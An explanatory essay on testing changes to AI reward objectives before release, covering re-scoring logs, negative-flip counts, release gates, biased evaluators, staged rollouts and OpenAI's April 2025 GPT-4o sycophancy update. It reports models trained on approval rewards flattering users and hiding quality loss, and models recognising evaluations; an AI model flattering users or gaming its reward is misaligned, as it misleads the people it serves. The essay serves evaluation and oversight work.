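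Developers of language models often compare reward models by benchmark score, which measures how reliably a model prefers the better answers in a test set. The highest scorer may not train the best policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), one such benchmark, reports that the policy can end up significantly worse if it and the reward model come from different model families. Moving a reward model to a new base model is therefore a substantial change, even if its score improves. A higher score does not guarantee less social bias either, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which compares five reward models.

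A more detailed method is to compare how each model scores individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks tokens by the reward they receive from each of ten reward models. The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. Two versions of a reward model usually share a vocabulary, so a team could rank every token under both versions and examine those whose rank changed most. Published comparisons of successive versions of one production reward model seem to be rare.

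### Re-scoring logged outputs

A simpler check is for the operator to score a fixed set of logged outputs under both objectives and list the pairs whose order has changed. This requires no canonical form or correlation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a similar check in a reward-design method called CARD. Before training on a new reward, CARD checks that it ranks successful attempts recorded in earlier rounds above failed ones. OpenAI has also audited a personality reward by comparing paired outputs.

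If the log includes each component's score, the operator can calculate the weight at which each pair's ranking flips without running a model. In this invented log, each answer has a quality score followed by an approval score.

| Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | B overtakes A when w passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a business plan | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Question about a symptom | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.57 |
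| Request for a recipe | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.68, 0.70 | 0.17 |

Raising w from 0.25 to 0.3 flips only the business plan, and a reviewer can read both answers and decide whether that change was intended. The reviewer should also sort the flips by topic, because even if only 2 per cent of pairs flip across the whole log, those pairs could include most of the requests for criticism. If a language model does the scoring, scoring the log twice under the old objective shows how many flips are noise.

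Each pair should be two answers to the same prompt, or two episodes that start from the same state. Gleave and colleagues tested the simpler method of correlating total scores over all recorded episodes and found that it can mislead when starting states vary. It gave a distance of 0.56 between two rewards that differed only by shaping.

Re-scoring cannot test outputs that nobody has logged, just as the expert's transitions did not expose Mirage. An operator can widen the set by adding answers from older versions and answers that people wrote to be bad in particular ways. The operator can also sample 50 answers per prompt from the incumbent and read those that score highest under each objective. These give an early view of what stronger optimisation will favour, but only among answers the incumbent can already produce.

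### Estimating a policy's value from the log

The operator can find out how the incumbent policy would score under the new objective just by averaging the new scores over that policy's log. Estimating a different policy's score from the same log requires off-policy evaluation. Before training there is no candidate policy to evaluate, so the operator has to choose a stand-in for the policy that training might produce.

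Suppose the incumbent gives the candid answer 90 per cent of the time, and the stand-in gives the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time. Importance weighting multiplies each logged score by the stand-in's probability of giving that answer, divided by the incumbent's. The weight is 0.4/0.9, or 0.444, for a candid answer and 0.6/0.1, or 6, for a flattering one. If a log of ten answers contains one flattering answer, the estimate at w = 0.3 is

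(9 × 0.444 × 0.68 + 1 × 6 × 0.69) / 10 = 0.686

which is the stand-in's true average. By chance, the ten answers might include two flattering ones, and then the estimate is 1.07. About a third of such logs would include none, and then it is 0.30. No answer scores below 0.68 or above 0.69, so both estimates are absurd. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by ten keeps the estimate within the possible range, but it can't make up for flattering answers that are missing from the log. Even a log of 1,000 answers in the expected proportions is only about as informative as 265 answers from the stand-in itself.

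The problem grows with the number of decisions, because the weights multiply. The heating controller makes 96 decisions a day. If the two policies' probabilities differ by only 10 per cent at each decision, the weight for a whole day can be from 0.00004 to 9,400, and a few days will dominate the estimate. Wulfe and colleagues note that importance sampling can have a large variance and is unbiased only when the evaluator knows the policy that produced the data. Other methods predict the missing rewards with a regression model, or combine one with importance weights, but the model's errors then affect their estimates.

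Operators who want to use this method later should log the probability of each output when the system produces it. The method cannot work for a planner that always picks the action that scores best under its objective, because the alternatives have zero probability and never appear in the log. For such a planner, the operator can instead use the world model to predict what the alternatives would have led to.

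Estimating each component separately is also worthwhile. Under the new objective, the stand-in's total is 0.686, slightly above the incumbent's 0.681, but its average quality is 0.68, compared with 0.78 for the incumbent.

### When close rewards give different policies

If the business plan example includes a third, useless answer that scores 0.1 on both components, the totals at w = 0.25 and w = 0.3 have a correlation of 0.9987 across the three answers, which makes the EPIC distance about 0.026. That is smaller than the 0.036 distance for the reward learned from labels that trained a near-expert policy in the maze. The correlation is high mostly because both versions score the useless answer far below the other two. A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will still switch from the candid answer to the flattering one.

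How far training moves a policy depends on the strength of the optimisation. Training for language models often includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to give the candid and the flattering answer, and leave out the useless one. With β at 0.1, raising w from 0.25 to 0.3 increases the share of flattering answers from 44 to 52 per cent. With β at 0.01, the same update increases it from 8 to 73 per cent, so a reviewer can't judge the size of the change from the new weight without knowing β.

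Combining updates can also cause a failure that none of them causes alone. Suppose one engineer proposes raising the weight w from 0.25 to 0.28, and another proposes recalibrating the approval model so that the flattering answer scores 0.95 instead of 0.9. The candid answer leads by 0.688 to 0.684 with only the new weight, and by 0.700 to 0.688 with only the recalibration. With both changes, it loses by 0.688 to 0.698. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for GPT-4o's flattery, saying that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it.

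A release with five changes has 32 possible combinations, including the current objective with none of the changes applied. Few operators could afford to train a policy on each, but if a log already contains the component scores, re-scoring it under all 32 may take only minutes. The operator can then see which changes produce a flip only in combination, and either split the release or send those cases to a reviewer.

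## Building the regression tests and setting the pass mark

A newly trained policy may produce outputs that no log contains, so before a release the operator has to run behavioural tests on the policy itself and set a pass mark. The operator first has to decide which right answers the new objective is meant to change.

### Sorting the tests by intended change

A behavioural suite for a new objective needs tests for three kinds of behaviour: behaviour that must change, behaviour that must not change, and behaviour nobody has stated an expectation about. The release record contains much of what the operator needs to write tests for the first two. For release 8 of the heating controller, which doubled the discomfort weight, the operator might simulate last winter under both versions and use a suite like this invented one.

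| Class | What the test examines | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Must change | Rooms below 19 degrees at nine o'clock under release 7 | At least 80 per cent now reach 19 degrees |
| Must change | Total energy use | Rises by 6 to 10 per cent |
| Must not change | Rooms that stayed at or below 23 degrees | None goes above 23 |
| Must not change | Empty buildings | All stay on the night setting |
| Unknown | Every other room and hour | No number; an engineer inspects the 100 largest temperature changes |

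A candidate that doesn't warm the cold rooms should fail, even if it breaks nothing, because the release hasn't fixed the problem. Someone may have loaded the old weights by mistake.

The sorting has to happen before anyone sees the results. Engineers who notice that the candidate lets meeting rooms cool after lunch can easily persuade themselves that they wanted this all along. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar division for agents that modify themselves. A candidate must improve on at least one primary objective by a stated minimum, and no protected capability may fall by more than a stated tolerance. The team sets the primary objectives, protected capabilities and all the margins in advance.

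Someone other than the person who wrote the change should be responsible for the tests. The person who wrote it tends to test the effects they had in mind, and can adjust the candidate until it passes. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system in which an integration team supplies the test data and sets the required reliability, and a development team submits the models. Renggli and colleagues accept that the same people may fill both roles in practice, but test data becomes less useful when developers can see the results, so the team needs far more of it.

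For the unknown class, software can search for differences that nobody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that collects two models' responses to the same prompts and divides the prompts into two sets. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes a difference, for example that one model agrees with the user's premise more often. A statistical test then checks the claim.

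An empty list of differences is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) recommends comparing outputs as a check before deployment, but warns that its evaluation covers only the differences a method finds, so it can't show how many the method missed. The results also depend on the prompts. General chat prompts may reveal a change in tone but miss a change in how the model answers questions about medicines. When a search finds a difference, the owner of the tests can decide whether it is acceptable and add it to one of the other two classes for the next release.

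### Why the reward cannot be the yardstick

Requiring the candidate to earn more reward than the incumbent doesn't work as a pass mark when the reward is what has changed. In the business-plan example from the previous section, suppose training with an approval weight of 0.25 produced an incumbent that gives the candid answer, and training with 0.3 produced a candidate that gives the flattering one.

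Each policy should win under its own objective, so the comparison shows only whether training worked. A candidate that loses under its own objective has probably not finished training. But if the new weight is a mistake, the comparison won't reveal it, because the mistake raises the candidate's score.

The test therefore needs a measure that is independent of the change. For the heating controller, this can be a thermometer that doesn't feed into the reward. For the business plan, it can be a rule, written beforehand, that an acceptable answer names the plan's main weakness. An unchanged component of the reward can also help. Here the quality score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a drop that the total hides. But both policies learned to score well on that component and may exploit its errors, so a person or a separately trained grader should also check some of the answers.

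### Counting negative flips

With an outside yardstick, the operator can mark every case right or wrong under both versions. A negative flip is a case that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip in this way:

NFR = (number of cases the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong) / (number of all cases)

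In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) gave 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, to the language model Qwen2 and its successor, Qwen2.5. The counts below follow from their published figures.

| | Qwen2.5 right | Qwen2.5 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 right | 725 | 274 | 999 |
| Qwen2 wrong | 520 | 1,481 | 2,001 |
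| Total | 1,245 | 1,755 | 3,000 |

Exam accuracy rose from 33.3 to 41.5 per cent, but the newer model got 274 questions wrong that the older one had answered correctly. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, accuracy on the same exam fell by only 0.6 points, even though 277 answers changed from right to wrong and nearly as many changed from wrong to right.

The pass mark needs a defined denominator for the rate. The 274 flips are 9.1 per cent of all the questions but 27.4 per cent of those that Qwen2 had answered correctly, which is the figure Sheng and Lu report. This update would meet a 10 per cent limit only if the rate were calculated over all the questions.

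The negative flip rate over all cases also can't exceed the new model's error rate, as *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out. If a candidate fails on 2 per cent of cases, its negative flip rate is at most 2 per cent, even if the incumbent got all of those cases right. The paper therefore divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate to get the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. For Qwen2.5, 274 of the 1,755 errors are negative flips, or about 16 per cent.

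All of these measures depend on the right answer being the same for both versions. With a new objective, the operator should count negative flips only among the tests of behaviour that must not change. If the tests of behaviour that must change keep their old labels, every successful change will be counted as a regression.

Some apparent flips are only noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, both before and after an update. If the operator runs each version once, the chance of a pass followed by a failure is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent. A suite of 1,000 such questions would therefore show about 160 negative flips.

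*Beyond the Mean* (2026) runs each question several times and applies the Reliable Change Index, a test from clinical psychology. The index divides the observed change by the error expected from measurement alone, and counts a change as reliable if the ratio exceeds 1.96. In a simple version of the calculation, suppose the incumbent passes a question in 16 of 20 runs. If the candidate passes in 9, the drop of 0.35 is about 2.5 times its standard error of 0.14, so it is probably real. If the candidate passes in 13, the ratio is only about 1.1. The test would still wrongly flag about 25 of 1,000 unchanged questions as worse.

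### Predicting which cases will break

Large suites are expensive to run and label, so an operator might want to identify the likely flips from a signal that is easy to obtain, and test only those. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal by comparing six pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Llama 3 and 3.1, Mistral 0.2 and 0.3, Gemma 1.1 and 2, and, as a boundary case, Llama 2 and 3. Six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Each model answered every question once, always choosing the most probable next token so that others could reproduce the answers.

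Some of the signals described one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, such as how much more probability the new model assigned to its answer than the old model did. To test a signal, Sheng and Lu first predicted flips from the new model's confidence alone, then added the signal and checked whether the predictions improved. They scored predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen flip ranks above a randomly chosen case that stayed correct, so guessing scores 0.5.

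No signal worked for every task and pair of models. The new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and the other predictive signals rarely improved on it. But for the Gemma update on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, confidence scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Comparisons between versions helped most often with programming and harder mathematics, though not for every pair of models, and combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are uncertain because HumanEval produced only 10 to 17 flips per update.

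The flips also weren't all cases that were hard for the old model. The old model's low confidence identified them fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.74 to 0.84 for the five main pairs, but the scores on HumanEval were only 0.44 to 0.64.

These results also depend on knowing which answers the old model got right. Without this, the new model's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. In three cases, Sheng and Lu tested sending the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. The better signal in each case caught between 29 and 40 per cent of the flips, but accuracy clearly improved in only one case, because returning questions to the old model also loses the new model's corrections.

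An operator therefore can't rely on such a signal to decide which tests to skip. These updates may have changed the training data, architecture and objective together, so they don't show how flips behave when only the objective changes. In that case, the operator can also check logged component scores to see which pairs of answers are close to a tie.

### A gate that counts flips

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) bases its release gate on flips. Its pipeline improves a language-model agent by changing the agent's prompts, code and tools. In each round, it runs the agent on a set of development cases. A separate language model, without access to the agent's prompt or code, describes the symptoms of each failure, such as a missing step. Scripts then count the symptoms, and the pipeline builds one candidate with a statement of which symptoms the change should fix. The gate compares the candidate with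 the current version case by case. The criteria are few breaks, useful repairs, and repairs that match the stated intent.

On StableToolBench, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, AgentDevel's gate accepted eight of eleven candidates. The third candidate repaired 42 cases, more than any other, but broke 28. A gate based on the average would have accepted it for its net gain of 14 cases. AgentDevel's gate rejected it. The candidate had broken 4.0 per cent of the working cases, while no accepted candidate broke more than 0.7 per cent, and its repairs matched its stated intent less well.

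Zhang then removed the gate in an experiment on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. The accepted releases broke 95 working cases, compared with 18 with the gate, and the break rate rose from 3.1 to 14.8 per cent. Four releases exceeded a preset limit on breaks, compared with none before, but this difference is partly due to the gate being designed to reject such releases. The final score on separate test cases was slightly higher without the gate, at 35.0 compared with 34.2.

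Another variant let the language model that describes failures see the agent's prompt and code. The break rate more than doubled, to 6.7 per cent. The agent passed more of the development cases (83.5 per cent, up from 78.5) but scored lower on the separate test cases (32.5, down from 34.2). This is modest evidence, from one benchmark, that the people who judge a change should not see the details of how its author made it.

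A serious weakness of the design is that the gate uses the same development cases that the pipeline uses to find faults and propose repairs. By the end, the full pipeline's agent passed 78.5 per cent of those cases but scored only 34.2 on the separate test cases, so a candidate that breaks few development cases may still break many new ones. An operator should keep at least some of the gate's cases away from whoever builds the candidate. Zhang also leaves the thresholds to each team.

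### Tests that survive a change of objective

Relabelling a test suite for every objective release takes a lot of work. Metamorphic tests can reduce it, because they check a relation between two outputs and don't require a right answer for either. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, a colder forecast should never make the heating controller open the valves less. That should hold whether the discomfort weight is 1 or 2, although the valve settings will differ. Similarly, changing the founder's name in a business plan should not change a language model's verdict on it.

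In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) present a tool that uses such tests to compare successive text classifiers. It labels each relation by its expected effect on the output. Adding a negation may reverse the predicted sentiment, adding an emphatic adverb should shift the prediction in a known direction, and adding spaces should change nothing. The tool builds the pairs of inputs once and reuses them for every version. It counts only pairs whose original input both versions classify correctly, so that ordinary errors don't distort the comparison. The team decides in advance which relations can block a release and which only trigger a warning.

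The researchers tested four versions of a classifier: a base model, a retrained one, a smaller one trained to imitate its predecessor, and one with its numbers stored at lower precision. Testing each of the three updates on nine combinations of dataset and relations produced 27 reports containing 81 comparisons. Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved simple changes to the input, such as typing errors, capital letters or extra spaces.

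In one case, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46 to 73 per cent on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. But across 7,513 examples, the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69 to 45 per cent. A release check based only on accuracy would have passed this update. The count of 16 flagged changes depends on a threshold that users can adjust, and the pilot doesn't show how many of those changes would have mattered to anyone using the classifier.

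### Tests kept from past incidents

Failures that users have reported are another source of tests. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee et al., 2023) describes an early version of this practice at Amazon's Alexa. Alexa used reinforcement learning to choose which service should handle a spoken request, and regularly updated the policy from logged interactions. An update could improve average performance and still break a narrow but important group of requests, for which the researchers considered the reward metrics unreliable.

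The team kept about 50 examples from 10 to 15 past incidents. Each example recorded either a bad decision, which a new policy had to avoid, or the desired decision, which it had to match. Hand-written emergency rules already handled some of these requests, so the gate also estimated how likely the new policy was to receive them. In the researchers' example, a policy fails a test with 99 per cent certainty but would handle the request only 5 per cent of the time, so the failure is less worrying.

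Two thirds of the examples went into training and the rest were kept for testing. Without that split, the policy could pass by memorising the incidents. Each example was also marked active or deprecated. This is useful when an objective changes, because a complaint that was valid under release 5 may describe the intended behaviour of release 8. The owner of the tests should retire such a case openly and give a reason, because its author may otherwise delete it to get the release through.

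About 17 test examples can show whether known failures have returned, but they can't establish how often the system fails in general.

### How many cases the gate needs

Renggli and colleagues calculate how large a test set must be before a pass means much. To measure accuracy to within ε, with a chance of at most δ that the estimate is wrong by more than that, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

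n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Testing a single model to a precision of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) with a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001) takes 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000, labelled cases.

Testing 32 successive candidates on the same cases gives 32 chances of a misleading result. If the developers never see the results, it is enough to divide δ, the allowed chance of a misleading result, by 32, which raises the number of cases needed to 63,381. If they see whether each candidate passed, the number rises to 156,956.

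A candidate may pass by luck. Suppose 32 candidates are no better than the incumbent and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by accident. The chance that at least one passes is 81 per cent. The developers keep the lucky change and build the next one on it, so over time, even without cheating, their models come to fit the particular cases in the test set. After 32 visible results there are 2³² possible histories of passes and failures, each of which could lead to a different model, so the calculation has to divide δ by 2³² to cover them all.

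Renggli and colleagues' system, ease.ml/ci, raises an alarm when the team has used a test set the agreed number of times. The team then collects a new set and can give the old one to the developers. The team can also replace the test set as soon as any candidate passes. Until then the developers have seen only failures, so only one sequence of earlier results is possible at each step, and 63,381 cases are enough for up to 32 attempts.

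These figures are for measuring one model's accuracy. A gate that measures the difference between two models to the same precision needs 267,385 cases if the results stay hidden and 641,684 if they don't. The number of cases people have to label can be much smaller, because cases on which both models give the same answer don't affect the difference. If the models disagree on at most 10 per cent of cases, people have to label only 2,188 for a single candidate, which takes about three hours at five seconds each.

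That saving may not apply to an objective release, since its purpose is to change behaviour. If the two versions disagree on 40 per cent of cases, the operator needs about 34,000 labels by the same formula. Two language-model answers will also nearly always differ in wording, so the operator needs a quick way to recognise equivalent answers. Judging an answer about a business plan might take a minute, so 46,000 labels would take about 770 hours.

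Most teams will have to accept less precision. With a tolerance of five points instead of one, the figure for 32 visible results falls from 156,956 to 6,279. A gate with that tolerance can detect a large drop but may miss a three-point one, and teams should note this in the release record.

### Ruling out rare failures

Averages can hide failures that are rare but serious, and a test with no failures does not rule them out. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper limit on the plausible failure rate of approximately 3/n. If a system passes all 300 trials in a test, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

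An operator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails. At that rate, a system that answers a million requests a day would still fail 100 times daily. The heating operator who replays the fifty coldest mornings of last winter and finds no cold rooms has shown only that such failures affect fewer than about 6 per cent of similar mornings.

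The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand paraphrases of 100 prompts may provide little more evidence than the original 100. A simulator can generate 30,000 winter mornings overnight, but if its model of the building doesn't include stuck valves, the trials won't test how the system handles them.

To test for the most serious failures, the operator can search for inputs likely to cause them instead of sampling ordinary ones. This finds more failures per test but doesn't measure how often they occur in normal use. Lonkar recommends separate hard constraints for rare catastrophes, because they have little effect on an average score. For instance, a fixed limit on the temperature of the heating water should hold even when exceeding it would score better on the controller's objective.

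### Evaluators that favour the candidate

A larger test set reduces random error but not a grader's consistent bias towards the candidate. This bias is a particular risk with a new objective. If the same language model supplies the approval score in training and grades the answers at the release gate, training will have optimised the candidate to score well with that model.

Lonkar's rule corrects for this by using two evaluators. An operational evaluator, which is cheap enough for everyday use, scores the candidate and the incumbent on n fresh cases. A slower reference procedure, such as blind human judgement, also scores both versions on a separate calibration sample of m cases. The difference between the evaluators on that sample shows how much the cheap one overstates the candidate's lead. The rule then calculates a cautious estimate of the true lead:

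L = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − b − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

Here d is the candidate's average lead according to the cheap evaluator, and b is the average overstatement in the calibration sample. The square roots allow for sampling error, and e and c are the small error probabilities the team accepts for each sample. At least one primary objective must have an L above its required improvement, and every protected capability must have an L no lower than its permitted loss. Lonkar compares protected capabilities with a fixed reference version to guard against slow drift over many releases.

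Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation with 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each. Each candidate was equally likely to be beneficial (true effect +0.25) or harmful (true effect −0.10). The required improvement was 0.05. The naive gate used the same cautious margin for sampling error but did not correct for evaluator bias.

When the evaluator overstated every candidate by 0.25, a harmful one appeared to gain 0.15. With 20,000 cases in each sample, the naive gate's estimate for the first candidate would be about 0.15 − 0.022 = 0.128, which is above 0.05. The corrected estimate would be 0.15 − 0.022 − 0.25 − 0.044 = −0.166. The naive gate admitted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 should contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the gate probably failed nearly every time it could have. The calibrated rule admitted no harmful updates,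 so by the 3/n rule its failure rate in this simulation is below about 1 in 1,000.

The result depends on the numbers Lonkar chose. When the evaluator was unbiased or overstated candidates by only 0.10, the naive gate admitted no harmful updates either. In this design, the gate becomes vulnerable when the bias exceeds 0.15, the distance between a harmful candidate's true effect and the pass mark. The simulation involved no real agents, so it doesn't show how large evaluator bias usually is.

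Calibration also requires large samples. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted only 53 to 76 per cent of the beneficial candidates, although it accepted all of them with 20,000. Under Lonkar's planning formula, reliably detecting a margin of 0.10 with three metrics takes about 85,000 observations per metric for the first candidate and 232,000 for the hundredth. Few teams could collect that many human judgements, so most would have to use a rougher estimate of the bias.

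Even a large calibration sample fails if it comes from the wrong cases. In another simulation, every candidate was harmful, and the evaluator overrated them by 0.25 at the gate but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. With 100,000 cases in each sample, the calibrated rule admitted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. An operator could make the same mistake by checking a language-model judge against human judgments on recipe requests, where flattery hardly matters, and then relying on it to compare opinions of business plans.

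## Deciding to release, and watching the system in use

A candidate that passes the gate has met the written conditions, but a person still has to decide whether to release it. For release 8 of the heating controller, the head of building operations makes that decision. They can release the new objective to all forty buildings, try it in two, ask the engineers to split it into smaller changes, or refuse it.

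The decision is hardest when the evidence conflicts. Suppose every test passes, but the engineer who inspected the 100 largest temperature changes thinks the afternoons look odd and can't say why. The pass criteria don't cover this kind of concern, so the operator should decide beforehand who can delay a release without a failed test to justify it. One workable rule is that a tester's written objection blocks the release until someone either turns it into a test and runs it, or answers it in the release record. Without such a rule, the operator will usually go by the test results, because they are easier to defend in a meeting than an unexplained concern.

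The decision to release matters less if the operator puts the candidate into use in stages. The timings in the table are rough guesses for the heating controller.

| Method | What happens | What it can show about a new objective | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The candidate proposes settings, but the incumbent acts | Where the two versions disagree | Two or three weeks of varied weather |
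| Canary release | The candidate runs two buildings | Faults that appear only when the candidate acts | Hours for a stuck valve, weeks for complaints |
| A/B test | The operator assigns buildings to the two versions at random | The average effect on whatever the operator measures | A month or more |
| Long-term holdout | A few buildings stay on release 7 after the rest have moved | Effects that build up slowly | A heating season |

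### Shadow running and replayed conversations

In shadow running, the candidate receives the same live inputs as the incumbent, but the system logs the candidate's outputs without acting on them. This tests the trained candidate on current inputs without putting anyone at risk. However, the candidate's proposals have no effect on the inputs it receives next. Suppose a room is cold at six in the morning, and release 8 proposes the high setting while release 7 applies the low one. At a quarter past six the room is still cold, so release 8 proposes the high setting again. By nine o'clock the log contains a dozen such proposals, although two or three might have warmed the room if the system had applied them. An operator who added up the energy use of all the proposals would overestimate how much energy release 8 would use.

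Developers of language models can also use old conversations to test an update before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, describes a method that takes conversations with earlier models, has the candidate model write the next reply, and counts how often those replies contain misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time.

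Predicting the size of a change was harder. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares replay's forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the assumption that each rate would stay the same. Replay came closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. An operator can therefore use replay to look for large side effects of a new objective, but shouldn't rely on it to confirm that a rate has stayed the same.

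The paper separates two sources of error. Replayed tools may behave differently from real ones, and the old conversations may differ from those people will have with the new model. The researchers isolated the first by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any difference from its rate in real use had to come from the replay environment. The second matters more for a change of objective. If a new approval weight makes a model more flattering, some users may bring it wilder business plans by the tenth message, and the old model's conversations won't contain those messages.

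Replay has an advantage over most test suites because models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replay as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its Sol model.

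### Canary releases, A/B tests and holdout groups

A canary release lets the candidate act, so the operator can observe the consequences of its mistakes. The rarer the mistakes, the longer the canary has to run to detect them. Suppose a system answers a million requests a day and sends 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, to the candidate. If the incumbent fails badly once in 10,000 requests, a candidate that is no worse should produce about 10 such failures in ten days, and one that fails twice as often should produce about 20. An alarm set at 16 failures would go off about 5 per cent of the time for the first candidate and about 84 per cent of the time for the second. After one hour the canary would have answered only about 400 requests, and the operator would probably have seen no failures from either candidate.

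The operator also has to choose who gets the canary. If the head of building operations picks the two buildings with the most patient tenants, the complaints will fall whatever the new weight does. An A/B test avoids this by assigning people or buildings to the two versions at random, so that any difference larger than chance comes from the update. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

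n = 16p(1 − p) / Δ²

where p is the usual share of successes and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If people keep 80 per cent of the edits that a coding assistant makes, detecting a rise of two percentage points takes 6,400 edits in each group, and detecting half a point takes 102,400. Edits by the same person resemble one another, so the true numbers are higher. The heating operator has only forty buildings to divide and can detect only large effects.

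A popular service can collect 100,000 cases within hours, but those cases don't show how people will behave after a month. People who work in warmer offices may start to dress more lightly, and then complain about temperatures they used to accept. To find effects like this, the operator can keep a randomly chosen holdout group on the old objective for months after everyone else has moved. The holdout group goes without the improvement, and the operator has to maintain the old objective along with its matching critic. If the group stays on release 7 while the other buildings go through releases 8, 9 and 10, the comparison shows the combined effect of all three releases, but not the effect of each.

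### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these checks on an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and still released a version that was markedly sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

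The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward component based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says users' votes can favour agreeable answers, and the memory feature sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

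A new component can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight doesn't change. In the business-plan example, if quality has a fixed weight of 1 and approval is added with a weight of v, the candid answer scores 0.8 + 0.4v and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9v. The flattering answer scores higher once v passes 0.4, even though the release record would correctly describe the quality weight as unchanged.

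OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor separate tests of each change. User votes are unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. Some forms were already common in the base models, and excessive validation jumped during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Removing a vote-based reward may therefore undo an increase in flattery without removing flattery altogether.

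Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it. The deployment process had no test for it either, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

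OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and chose to launch, which it later described as the wrong call. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case.

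### Why an approval test cannot check an approval reward

OpenAI's A/B tests measured votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had added votes to the reward, so successful training could be expected to raise votes whether or not the new component was a good idea.

The business-plan example shows how misleading an A/B test result can be. Under the stronger optimisation considered earlier, raising the approval weight from 0.25 to 0.3 increased the share of flattering answers from 8 to 73 per cent. If the approval score is the share of readers who would give an answer a thumbs-up, an A/B test would show approval rising from 44 to 77 per cent. It would not show average quality falling from 0.78 to 0.65, because no reader votes on whether the answer left out the plan's main weakness.

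Users' votes in the A/B test can still show that a reward model is wrong about what people like. If the model predicted a thumbs-up for flattery and users turned out to dislike it, approval in the test would fall. But the votes can't show whether approval deserved more weight.

Running the test for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may be a better reward, but once long-term satisfaction is part of the objective, a holdout study that measures satisfaction no longer checks the objective independently.

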